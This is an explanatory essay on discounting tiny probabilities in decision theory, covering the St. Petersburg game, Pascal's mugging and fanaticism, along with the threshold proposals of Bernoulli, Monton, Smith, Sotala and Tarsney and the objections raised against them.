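# Personal thresholds for ignoring tiny probabilities

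## Expected utility, tiny probabilities and the rule of ignoring them

Probability discounting is the view in decision theory that an agent choosing under risk should, or at least may, treat very small probabilities as zero. The agent ignores any possibility whose probability is below a threshold, written ε. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended it again in 2019, calls it Nicolausian discounting and leaves the exact threshold to each agent. The view departs from expected utility theory, which is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

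### Expected utility

A prospect is a list of the outcomes an option might lead to, with the probability of each. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how good it is by the agent's lights. Multiply each utility by its probability, add up the products, and the total is the expected utility of the prospect:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o), summing over every possible outcome o.

Suppose a gamble gives 100 units of utility with probability 0.1 and 5 units with probability 0.9. Its expected utility is 10 + 4.5 = 14.5. An agent who maximises expected utility takes the gamble over a sure 14 units and turns it down for a sure 15.

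*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses two standard arguments for maximising expected utility. The first is that an agent who faces many gambles will almost certainly do best, on average, by maximising expected utility each time. The second rests on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves like a maximiser of expected utility. Kosonen points out that the first argument is weak for small probabilities. If the good outcome is so rare that it probably won't occur even in a very long run of choices, an agent who keeps betting on it will almost certainly end up worse off. The second argument remains, and anyone who ignores small probabilities has to reject at least one of its axioms.

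### Small chances of enormous goods

The formula sets no limit on how large a utility can be. Bernoulli saw what this allows in 1713, when he sent the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort some puzzles about dice. Gabriel Cramer later swapped the die for a coin, and a version of his puzzle is now the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n flips, the player wins 2^n units of utility, so heads on the first flip pays 2, heads on the second pays 4, and so on. The chance of its taking exactly n flips is 1/2^n, which makes the expected utility

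(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without bound, so a maximiser of expected utility would give up any finite amount of utility for a single play, even though the game yields 4 units or less three times in four. Stranger still, the maximiser values the game above every prize it offers.

Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, answered that extra money matters less the more of it someone already has. That works for cash, but the prizes here are already in units of utility. Doubting that any bank could pay does not help much either. Hájek and Smithson reply that any probability above zero that the offer is genuine leaves the expected utility infinite (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*).

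*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents a similar problem without infinite value. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 unit. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance (10^-16) that the mugger has magical powers and will keep his word. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. At Pascal's own probability, the promise has an expected value of 100 units, more than the 1 unit he would lose, so he hands over the wallet.

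An obvious objection, which Kosonen credits to Peter Baumann, is that Pascal should trust the mugger less the more the mugger promises. If the probability of delivery falls faster than the promise grows, no promise is big enough to make paying worthwhile. That may well be right about muggers, but it is a claim about what to believe, and it protects only agents whose probabilities fall this fast. If someone gives even a tiny fixed probability to the mugger's being able to deliver whatever he promises, a large enough promise can still make paying worthwhile.

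For a sure good worth u and any probability p above zero, a prize worth more than u/p has an expected utility greater than u when offered at probability p. If utility has no upper bound, there is always such a prize. Maximising expected utility with unbounded utility therefore leads to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than any probability above zero, however small, of a large enough good. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) gives an example about charity. A donor can save a thousand lives for certain, or fund research with a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research has the higher expected utility, because it produces a billion happy lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

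Some philosophers accept fanaticism anyway, because the alternatives have problems of their own. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces the probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks like an obvious improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. To avoid this, the person must either refuse a swap at some point or deny that "better than" is transitive (that if A is better than B and B than C, then A is better than C). An agent who discounts small probabilities refuses at a definite point. If the threshold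 ε is 1 in 10,000, the agent makes the first 9,205 swaps and refuses the next, though it is almost indistinguishable from the one before.

The main alternative to discounting keeps probabilities as they are and puts an upper limit on utility, so that no prize can be big enough to make up for a tiny chance of winning it. Barrett calls this the orthodox reply to fanaticism, and the usual axioms of expected utility theory entail such a limit. Barrett objects that the limit also affects choices where the odds are good. If saving a thousand lives already brings total utility close enough to the limit, saving them for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving 10^27 lives.

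### Bernoulli's rule

Nicolas Bernoulli first stated his own solution in a letter to Montmort of 20 February 1714, which Richard Pulskamp translates in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Bernoulli wrote that the fair price of a gamble is not always its expectation, because cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls" even when they would pay a great deal. He likewise thought that a ticket in a lottery with one or two huge prizes is worth less than its share of the total prize money.

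Nicolaus's uncle Jakob Bernoulli had already proposed a similar idea, as Neugebauer (2010) recounts in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*. Jakob called an event morally certain if its probability is so close to full certainty that nobody could perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is no larger than that difference. He wanted the magistrates to fix the level for moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that a judge would have a reference point and could not favour one side.

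Nicolaus was less hopeful about fixing a threshold. In a 1728 letter to Cramer, he conceded that the limits of these small probabilities are not precise, and that there is no more reason to treat 1/100 as zero than 1/99. He then imagined a sensible man who will not pay 20 coins for the game, and tried to work out which probabilities the man is ignoring. He tried both adding together the chances of all the large prizes and taking each prize separately, and was not sure which was right. Cramer, who preferred to cap the value of money, replied that he could find his own cap by consulting himself but could never fix the point at which a probability counts as zero.

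Bernoulli's evidence was mostly about what people of good sense do, and Neugebauer's experiments give it some support. Subjects offered no more for versions of the game that could run past six tails in a row than for shorter ones. Neugebauer concludes that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1/64 or less, though the experiments don't show whether they were right to.

### Outcome by outcome

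The simplest modern version of the rule, outcome-by-outcome discounting, applies the threshold to each outcome separately. The agent removes from a prospect every outcome with a probability below ε, divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to one, and then calculates expected utility as usual. With any ε above 10^-16, Pascal ignores the magical repayment and keeps his wallet.

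The rule depends on how finely outcomes are divided, and there is no natural way to divide them. There are about 8 × 10^67 ways to order a deck of cards, so any particular order is improbable enough to ignore, yet every shuffle produces one. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example in which someone offers the agent a year of happy life. Suppose the threshold ε is one in a billion. If the agent treats the year as a single outcome, it has probability one and counts in full. But if the agent divides it into a trillion slightly different years, each with a chance of one in a trillion, the rule excludes them all and the offer is worth nothing.

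Kosonen considers a natural repair, treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This handles the cards, since nobody minds what order they come in, but not a game from Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*. A machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large N, and pays the player that many dollars. The game is plainly worth playing. But every payoff is different, and if N is large enough, each is less likely than ε. The agent could lower ε until some payoff is no longer ignored, but this fails in the limiting case of an ideal dart that might land on any point of a board, with a different utility at each point, because each point has probability zero.

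### Cutting off the tails

Pruss's game suggests what went wrong. What makes the St. Petersburg game and the mugging objectionable is the influence of extreme results that almost never happen, and a prospect can have a great many improbable outcomes without any of them being extreme. Beckstead and Thomas therefore propose tail discounting, which sets aside the best and worst results of a prospect where the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below ε. In the careful version that Kosonen spells out, the agent does the following:

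1. Put the outcomes in order from worst to best.
2. Starting from the best, remove outcomes until their probabilities add up to ε. Do the same from the worst. If removing the whole of an outcome would overshoot, remove only part of its probability.
3. Divide what is left by 1 − 2ε, so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Calculate the expected utility of this middle portion, and prefer the prospect with the higher figure.
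5. If two prospects tie, compare their ordinary expected utilities, with nothing removed.

A drum holds 1,000 tickets, and an agent draws one at random. Tickets 1 to 999 each pay their own number in units of utility, and ticket 1,000 pays a trillion. The expected utility of the draw is a little over a billion units, nearly all of it from ticket 1,000. With a threshold of ε = 0.01, outcome-by-outcome discounting ignores every ticket, because each has a probability of 0.001, and so leaves the agent with nothing to evaluate. Tail discounting removes only the ten lowest tickets and the ten highest. Tickets 11 to 990 remain, and they pay 500.5 units on average, which is about what a sensible person would expect.

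Two of Kosonen's prospects show why the tiebreaker and the precise wording of the second step are needed. The example counts a dollar as one unit and sets ε at 0.03, which is unrealistically high.

| | Prospect A | Prospect B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of nothing | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Probability of $10 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Probability of $100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Value, outcome by outcome | 5.05 | 5.00 |
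| Value, tails removed | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| Ordinary expected utility | 6.00 | 6.90 |

B is the same as A except that one percentage point of probability has moved from $10 to $100, so B must be better. Outcome-by-outcome discounting ranks A higher because it ignores the $100 prize in both prospects, and B had the better chance of winning it. Tail discounting removes exactly 0.03 of probability from each end of both prospects. The remaining middle portions are identical, so the prospects tie, and the tiebreaker favours B. An agent who removed only whole outcomes would again get 5.05 for A and 5.00 for B.

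Tail discounting can still favor long shots. Barrett adds to the donor case a 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever the donor does. An outcome that good now has a total probability well above any plausible ε, so it no longer lies in the tail, and the rule again favors the research with its 10^-18 chance of success. Barrett prefers to remove the tails from the difference an option makes, which avoids this problem. Kosonen objects more generally that tail discounting violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which exposes the agent to money pumps, sequences of trades that end in a sure loss. These are serious problems, but fanaticism has serious problems too.

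### What the rule leaves open

No version of the rule supplies a value for ε. Pruss, whose own proposal also trims both tails, calls the threshold "mysterious" even after making everything else precise. The figures Kosonen collects vary widely. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000 and the Marquis de Condorcet at 1 in 144,768, while Monton's is roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion. All three thresholds rule out Pascal's mugger, though Monton's does so by a factor of only about five. Monton would still take into account risks that Buffon would ignore, across a range of more than eleven orders of magnitude.

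If one threshold is correct for everyone, at most one of these three numbers is right. If not, the right threshold might depend on the decision, as the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith allows, or on who is making it. Jakob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set the threshold, while Monton leaves it to the individual. Kosonen finds a subjective threshold reasonable for a person's own preferences, but less so for judging which prospects are morally better.

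Monton thinks rational agents ought to discount tiny probabilities, while Smith argues only that they may. Smith reasons that no norm of rationality can demand infinite precision, so an agent who is supposed to ignore outcomes of probability zero must have some leeway to ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to zero. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it loses much of the rule's appeal because it implies that an agent who chooses not to discount and pays a fortune for one round of the St. Petersburg game has done nothing irrational.

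## Monton's proposal that each agent sets a threshold within reason

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) begins his case for ignoring small probabilities with the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging. He argues that in such situations people who maximise expected utility will very probably, and needlessly, end up "poor and on death's door". He means "death's door" literally, since, as Kosonen explains, he suggests that the prizes could be days of life, which, unlike money, may not lose value as they accumulate. A maximiser would stake all their remaining days on one play and almost certainly die soon afterwards.

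### Why maximisers end up badly off

Pruss (2023), in *Is St Petersburg really a paradox of infinity?*, argues that infinity has little to do with the St Petersburg paradox. Suppose playing requires enduring a decade of torture. An expected utility maximiser would accept this for the full game, but also for some version that stops after a fixed number of flips and gives no prize if heads has not come up by then. With prizes of 2^n units, each possible flip adds one unit of expected utility, so a game of at most N flips is worth N units. If the torture is as bad as a million units are good, a maximiser accepts it for a game of 1,000,001 flips. Only prizes from the twentieth flip onwards are worth more than a million units, and the chance of getting that far is about 1 in 524,000. Pruss takes this to support Monton, and a reader's comment on the post points out that Monton also uses a shortened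 game that ends in a guaranteed prize.

Shortened games can also support the opposite conclusion. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alan Hájek and Harris Nover reason that the full game is worth at least as much as any shortened version. Since the value of the shortened versions rises without limit, they conclude that the full game is worth paying any finite amount to play. Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether it is ever sensible to accept a near-certain disaster because the expected utility is high enough.

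According to Kosonen, Monton rejects maximising expected utility because "you only live once". He thinks the rule gives too little weight to how a person's life actually goes. A high average over many lives doesn't help someone who has only one life and has gambled it away.

### From the complaint to the rule

Kosonen reports that Monton rejects an upper limit on utility for ethical reasons. More people can always be added to the calculation, and their utilities matter however many others already exist.

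That leaves the probabilities, and Monton thinks tiny ones have to be set to zero, since the mugger could offset any smaller reduction. If an agent cut every probability below one in a million to a thousandth of its real size, the mugger would only have to promise a thousand times as much. Monton admits that he has no "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory" to offer yet.

In another comment on Pruss's post, a reader argues that calling A twice as valuable as B can only mean that a 50% chance of A is worth exactly as much as B for certain. If that is what utilities mean, nobody can ignore a small chance of a prize and still say that the prize has an enormous utility. Pruss replies that people immediately judge it twice as valuable to rescue two drowning people as one. They do not immediately judge that a 50% chance of rescuing two is as good as rescuing one for certain, so the judgements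 seem to be different. Monton needs something like this reply because, under his rule, agents ignore small probabilities regardless of the utilities, which makes sense only if an agent can know how large a utility is before deciding which gambles to take.

### One in two quadrillion

Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16, comes from coin flips. According to Kosonen, he treats the chance of getting at least 50 tails in a row as negligible. Buffon and Condorcet based their thresholds on the chance of dying. Buffon's 1 in 10,000 was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet used the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's, a difference that would worry nobody. Barrett observes that defenders of discounting typically set the threshold this way, by appealing to intuitions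 about cases.

Under Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, an agent cannot ignore the chance of 50 tails in a row, which is 1 in 1.13 quadrillion, but can ignore the chance of 50 tails followed by a head, which is 1 in 2.25 quadrillion. The agent can therefore ignore the large prizes if they consider each one separately, but not if they add the chances together. In 1728, Nicolaus Bernoulli was unsure whether to treat such chances separately or together.

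The difference hardly affects the value of the St. Petersburg game, which is 50 units with outcome-by-outcome discounting and just under 51 with tail discounting. Barrett gives about 46, reasoning that Monton's threshold excludes everything after the 46th flip. But the chance of a first head on the 47th flip is about 1 in 141 trillion, well above the threshold.

Fifty units is still a lot to pay, given that Bernoulli's sensible man would not give 20 coins. Someone who pays 49 units comes out ahead only if the first five flips are all tails, which happens one time in 32. That person will very probably end up needlessly worse off, which is Monton's own objection to maximisers. Monton could answer that 1 in 32 is an ordinary probability and that losing 49 units does not ruin someone who has plenty. That may be right, but an agent who wants a price below 20 units has to choose a threshold above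 roughly one in a million, and Monton's argument gives that agent no reason to prefer Monton's threshold.

### Subjective within reason

He doesn't ask anyone to adopt it. In section 6.1 of his paper, as Kosonen reports, Monton holds that the threshold is subjective within reason. There is no objective threshold for everybody, and each individual decides where to put their own. The reasoning can be set out in steps, some of which have to be supplied:

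1. In some situations, agents who count every small probability in full will needlessly end up badly off, with high probability. (Monton)
2. A rational agent does not follow a rule that leads to this. (Supplied, though Monton's argument plainly relies on it)
3. A limit on utility is ethically unacceptable, and it does not help to shrink small probabilities without setting them to zero. (Monton)
4. So a rational agent has some threshold above zero and ignores probabilities below it. (Monton)
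5. The reasons for having a threshold exclude some numbers as too high or too low, but they leave many others. (Supplied)
6. If the reasons leave many thresholds, none of these is the correct one for everybody, and an agent may adopt any of them. (Supplied)
7. So each agent may set their own threshold, within reason. (Monton)

Most of the argument's difficulties lie in steps 5 and 6. Somemight reject step 5 because there could be a correct number that nobody has found a way to identify. Step 6 claims both that no threshold is correct for everybody and that, as Monton holds, individuals have a choice about their own. The first claim could be true without the second. Perhaps a person of 30 and a person of 80 ought to have different thresholds because they have different amounts of life to lose, in which case neither would have a choice.

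The idea that you only live once offers some support for letting each agent set a threshold. If discounting is meant to protect the one life that an agent has, it seems natural to let the agent decide which remote possibilities to ignore. People already have considerable freedom to decide how much risk to take with their own lives. This defence is weaker when somebody else bears the risk.

The words "within reason" don't specify any limits, but Monton's other claims imply some. He thinks discounting is compulsory, which rules out a threshold of zero. But an agent with a threshold of 10^-100 obeys this rule and still hands over the wallet in Pascal's mugging, because the mugger's 10^-16 is far above it. If agents could set their thresholds as low as they liked, they could always choose one below the mugger's probability, so the duty to discount would never require anyone to refuse a mugger.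 It would only prevent them from paying without limit for the St. Petersburg game, whose expected value is only 332 units even with a threshold of 10^-100. So "within reason" has to include a lower limit that is high enough to exclude the gambles Monton objects to.

The range of reasonable thresholds needs an upper limit too, because ordinary prudence rules out thresholds as high as 0.6 or 1 in 50. An agent with a threshold of 0.6 would ignore both sides of a fair coin. A threshold of 1 in 50 is less absurd, but an agent who used it would ignore their lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, which is about 1 in 100 according to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

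### A smooth discount function and repeated decisions

A sharp threshold treats nearly identical gambles very differently. If one prize has a probability just above ε and a far larger prize has a probability just below it, the agent always takes the smaller prize. The same forum post describes Monton's remedy, a discount function that falls smoothly to zero, so that a probability only just above the threshold counts for almost nothing. A simple function, offered here only as an illustration, gives a probability p the weight

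w(p) = (p − ε)/(1 − ε) if p is above ε, and w(p) = 0 otherwise.

A chance 1% above the threshold then counts for about a hundredth of its actual probability. A chance twice the threshold counts for about half, and a chance a thousand times the threshold loses only about 0.1%. For any given prize, the value of the gamble falls gradually to zero as its probability approaches ε.

Beckstead and Thomas doubt that a smooth function prevents fanaticism if utility has no upper limit. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends the opposite view, and the disagreement depends on where the function reaches zero. If it reaches zero only at p = 0, every real chance keeps some weight, and a large enough prize can make up for any reduction. If it reaches zero at some ε above 0, chances below ε get no weight however large the prize, so the function avoids fanaticism, but only because it still has a threshold.

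A smooth function also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Kosonen objects that wherever the threshold lies, a gamble just above it seems no less objectionable than one just below. With a smooth function, a chance 1% above ε still has some weight, so a big enough prize at those odds is still better than any sure thing. The agent also has to choose the shape of the curve, since two people with the same ε could reduce the probabilities above it at quite different rates. If the threshold is subjective, that shape presumably is too.

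Monton's other refinement concerns risks that build up. The forum post, citing Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, puts the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive at about one in a million, or 1 in 500 million per mile. A driver with Buffon's threshold could ignore the danger on any trip shorter than 50,000 miles, and so might never wear a seatbelt. Monton could in principle ignore it too, but his threshold is so low that he would have to divide the journey into stretches of less than half a millimetre. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem of this kind for discounting in 2016. Kosonen reports that Monton and Smith both answer that an agent should judge relevantly similar choices together. The driver then considers a lifetime of trips and puts on the seatbelt. According to the forum post, Monton declines to say how to group the choices. The grouping matters most to people with high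 thresholds, because they would otherwise ignore the most everyday risks.

### Smith's permission to discount

Nicholas J. J. Smith came to discounting from a different puzzle, the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004. A player again flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes an odd number of flips n, the player wins 2^n/n units. If it takes an even number, the player loses that amount. The expected utility is

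1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms in this order approaches about 0.69. But the game doesn't fix an order for its outcomes, and rearranging the terms can make them add up to any number, so expected utility theory gives the game no definite value. An agent who ignores outcomes with probabilities below some threshold has only finitely many terms left, and a finite sum is the same in any order. The total is about 0.68 at Monton's threshold and about 0.73 at Buffon's.

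Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, asks whether the value that an ideally rational agent places on a gamble depends only on the values of its outcomes and their probabilities. Anyone who lets agents choose their thresholds must answer no. Two agents could agree about every prize and every probability in the Pasadena game but value the game differently because one uses Monton's threshold and the other uses Buffon's.

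Smith's argument that rationality cannot demand infinite precision supports only a permission to discount tiny probabilities. As Kosonen explains, Smith claims only that each situation has some suitable threshold ε, which can differ from one situation to another.

It is harder to settle whether Smith's ε may also vary between two agents who face the same problem. A situation might include facts about who is deciding, but that would only make the threshold depend on the agent, not let the agent choose it. The argument from precision does not show that agents may choose their thresholds either, because a norm that cannot require infinite precision could still require everybody to take account of probabilities down to 10^-20.

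Another limit on Smith's proposal, Kosonen notes, is that the threshold might not apply to gambles with only finitely many possible outcomes. Pascal's mugging is such a gamble, since the mugger either delivers or doesn't. So is a St. Petersburg game that stops after a million flips. If Smith's permission does not cover these cases, it solves the puzzles about infinite games but not the finite ones that Monton also cares about.

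### Two separate permissions

Whether an agent may decline to discount tiny probabilities is logically independent of whether an agent who does discount them may choose the threshold.

| | One threshold for everyone | Agents may choose among several thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting is required | Everyone ignores probabilities below the same ε | Everyone ignores some small probabilities, and each agent decides how small |
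| Discounting is only permitted | Each agent ignores either everything below the same ε or nothing | Each agent ignores either everything below a threshold of their own or nothing |

Monton's view belongs at the top right. Jakob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set the threshold for judges, which would have put judges at the top left. Smith's view belongs in the bottom row, and its column depends on whether his ε can vary by choice as well as by situation.

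The position at the bottom left is consistent but a little odd. It might let an agent ignore all probabilities below one in a million, or ignore none, but forbid the agent to ignore only those below one in a billion. A tax office might similarly let people round every figure to the nearest dollar or report exact cents, with nothing in between, but it is hard to see why discounting should work that way. Someone who makes discounting optional will therefore find it hard to rule out some choice of threshold, at least downwards.

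Monton can let people choose their own thresholds while ruling out zero, just as a school can let pupils choose which language to study while requiring them to study one.

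## Other reasons why thresholds might differ between agents

An agent's threshold might depend on the agent's circumstances without being up to the agent, just as people have different shoe sizes but don't choose them. A threshold of this kind is agent-relative.

Nicholas J. J. Smith's principle permitting agents to discount tiny probabilities leaves room for personal thresholds. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it allows the threshold, ε, to vary with both the agent and the situation. A single ε for every case would let people ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million events. But the principle doesn't specify what determines ε or give agents permission to choose it.

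### A boundary with no sharp edge

Perhaps the threshold is the same for everybody but vague, with clear cases on both sides and no sharp point between them. Barrett, citing the philosopher Martin Peterson, thinks anyone who discounts small probabilities should prefer a vague threshold to a sharp one, and finds it ridiculous that Condorcet put the threshold at exactly 1 in 144,768.

Barrett also uses vagueness to answer the continuum argument for fanaticism, which has the same form as the devil's swaps in Beckstead and Thomas's story. Every step looks like an improvement, yet an agent with a sharp threshold has to refuse one of them because of a tiny drop in probability. Barrett replies as follows:

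1. The argument assumes that a large enough good can always make up for a slightly smaller chance of getting it, provided that the chance stays above zero. People who discount small probabilities should accept this only when neither chance is negligible.
2. Each step must then meet two conditions. The smaller chance of the greater good must be better if neither chance is negligible, and the drop in probability must not turn a chance that matters into a negligible one.
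3. The first condition can hold all the way along, so the argument depends on the second condition's holding at every step.
4. It does seem to hold at every step, but so does the claim that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites paradox. Since the reasoning fails for heaps, nobody should trust it for probabilities.

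Theories of vagueness differ on where such reasoning goes wrong, and Barrett doesn't need to settle that. If the boundary is vague, we should expect every stopping point to look wrong, even though the agent must stop somewhere. This is a good answer for people who already think that some chances are negligible. It won't persuade fanatics, who think that no chance above zero is negligible and so see no boundary that could be vague. Against them, Barrett relies on how implausible fanaticism is.

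A vague boundary doesn't by itself let an agent pick a point within it. Barrett borrows a comparison from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield. There is probably no exact number of seconds after which a parent looking away from a child becomes negligent. But if 40 seconds is a borderline case, a parent can't make it acceptable by adopting it as a personal limit. It is still unclear whether looking away for that long is negligent.

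The main theories of vagueness don't by themselves lead to Monton's view. Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If so, there is one correct threshold, and an agent who picks a number has almost certainly picked the wrong one. Others think that claims about borderline cases are neither true nor false, so it is neither true nor false that the agent may ignore a borderline chance. Monton's view requires the further claim that agents may treat borderline cases however they like, which may be right but needs its own argument.

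The two views differ on how much to pay for the St. Petersburg game. Suppose the borderline region runs from Monton's threshold, at which the game is worth about 50 units, to Buffon's, at which it is worth about 13. Paying 10 units is then clearly sensible, paying 60 clearly isn't, and paying 30 is a borderline case for everyone. A permissivist who allows both thresholds would instead say that Monton should pay 30 units, Buffon should not, and neither is making a mistake.

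People sometimes need an exact threshold even when the boundary is vague. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016), a dialogue about when an event is too improbable to attribute to chance, concedes that "sufficiently small" is imprecise, with many borderline cases, and that different fields may need different thresholds. It then assumes that each field has agreed on one. Such an agreement makes the boundary precise, but it requires everyone in the field to use the same number.

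### How often the chance will come up

Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, connects the threshold to the agent's expected lifetime. On this view, long-run averages give no reason to take a bet that is too unlikely to pay off in that time. Suppose somebody offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and the agent thinks there is a 10^-21 chance that they will deliver. Even an agent who accepted such a deal every second for 60 years, about 1.9 billion deals, would have a 99.9999999998% chance of never seeing one pay off.

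Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a chance if the agent expects it to come off less than once in a lifetime. Since some people will want to be more careful than that, Sotala replaces "once" with an adjustable number, R. If n is the number of times that the agent will face a chance of a given size, the threshold is

ε = R/n.

Suppose two people both have R = 1 and face one such chance a day. Someone with 50 years left has about 18,000 chances to come, and ignores probabilities below 1 in 18,000. Someone with 5 years left ignores anything below about 1 in 1,800. Sotala finds this difference surprising at first but sensible on reflection, because people who might die soon want to concentrate on surviving, while people who expect long, safe lives can put some effort into long shots such as cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later.

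Sotala's worked example has three actions, which an agent can repeat for a lifetime of 1,000 units of time, with R = 1.

| Action | Time each attempt takes | Chance of paying off | Expected utility per attempt | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 10^-14 | Unimaginably large | About 3 × 10^-12 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

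The agent ignores B, however large its payoff, and does best by always choosing C. If its lifetime were 400 units, the agent would expect to receive C's payoff just 0.8 times. It would then ignore C too, and A would be the best choice.

Sotala admits to not knowing how to set R. A value of 1 is too high, because people would then not bother with seat belts. For the 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash to count, R has to be 0.01 or lower. The proposal doesn't specify how much lower, and a commenter on the post objects that anyone who picks a smaller R is just declaring the level at which they are willing to stop worrying. If agents may pick their own R, the proposal becomes another form of Monton's permissivism, since dividing R by 1,000 also divides the threshold by 1,000.

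Another commenter suggests that, instead of choosing R, an agent should use whatever threshold gives the best median outcome over a lifetime. The agent's circumstances would then completely determine the threshold. But a policy that ruins 49 people in 100 can still have an excellent median outcome.

It is also unclear whose lifetime should count. Sotala points out that a gamble which almost certainly fails for one person might still be a good strategy for that person's genes, or for a whole species. With one deal a second for 60 years and R = 1, a single person ignores chances below about 1 in 1.9 billion. For eight billion people making deals at the same rate, the threshold is about 1 in 15 quintillion. Pascal gave his mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, which is well above that threshold, so an agent who acted for all of humanity could not dismiss the mugger's offer on these grounds.

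A commenter's inverse lottery shows what can happen when many people each apply the rule to their own lives. Ten thousand people take tickets. One must pay $20,000, and the others each receive $1. Anyone with R = 1 who expects to enter fewer than 10,000 such lotteries ignores the chance of losing and takes a ticket. The organiser collects $20,000, pays out $9,999 and keeps $10,001.

Risk managers tie thresholds to circumstances in a different way. They call a risk *de minimis* if it is so small that people may ignore it, as Martin Smith explains in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022). (He is not the Nicholas Smith discussed above.) One method he describes compares a new risk with the risks people already run in everyday life. A regulator considering a food additive, for instance, would look at how likely people already are to suffer a similar harm. Critics reply that everyday risks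 vary between times and places, and that people don't always ignore them. If the method is sound, though, two regulators in different countries could be right to use different thresholds, which would depend on the everyday risks in each country rather than on the regulators' own choice.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Christian Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gets a similar result without setting any probability to zero. He starts from the principle, which hardly anyone rejects, that a rational agent never chooses a prospect if another available prospect stochastically dominates it. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance.

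In Barrett's example, option X saves 10 lives if a fair coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, while option Z saves 4 on heads and 9 on tails. Z does better on tails. But X has a 50% chance of saving at least 10 lives, while Z has no chance, and X is certain to save at least 5, while Z has only a 50% chance. For any number of lives, X is at least as likely as Z to save that many, so X stochastically dominates Z.

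Stochastic dominance seems too weak to settle most choices. For example, it doesn't rank one unit of value for certain against a 1 in 100 chance of 200 units. The certain option is more likely to yield at least 1 unit, but the gamble is more likely to yield at least 200, so neither dominates.

Many people care about the total amount of value in the world, and they are very uncertain how much there is apart from what they do themselves. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. He shows that with enough of it, a gamble with a higher expected value can dominate a safer option that it would not otherwise dominate.

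It helps to pick some target for the total value of the world. One sure unit makes the difference between hitting and missing the target only if the background falls short by no more than one unit. A gamble that pays V units with probability p makes the difference only if it pays off and the background falls short by no more than V units. The gamble therefore dominates the sure unit if, for every target,

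p × P(background is short by V or less) > P(background is short by 1 or less).

Suppose the agent's probabilities for the background peak in the middle and fall off exponentially on either side, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1,000 units. Then for any target, the chance that the background falls short by one unit or less is at most about a thousandth of the chance that it falls short at all. The 1 in 100 chance of 200 units now dominates the sure unit, so a rational agent has to take it. But a one-in-a-million chance of a prize never dominates the sure unit, however large the prize, because a millionth is less than a thousandth.

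The cut-off in this example is about 1 in 1,000, but for an agent so uncertain that the probabilities took 10 million units to fall by the same factor, it would be about 1 in 10 million. That agent would have to take the one-in-a-million chance if the prize were large enough. The cut-off also depends on the alternative, doubling if the sure thing is worth two units, and on the shape of the distribution. With a normal distribution, whose tails fall off much faster, no gamble that might pay nothing dominates the sure unit.

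Agents can't choose where this cut-off falls, because it depends on what they are uncertain about, but they can choose whether to ignore probabilities below it. Tarsney thinks that most people consider extreme long shots optional rather than irrational, and his principle treats them the same way. It permits both paying Pascal's mugger and refusing to pay.

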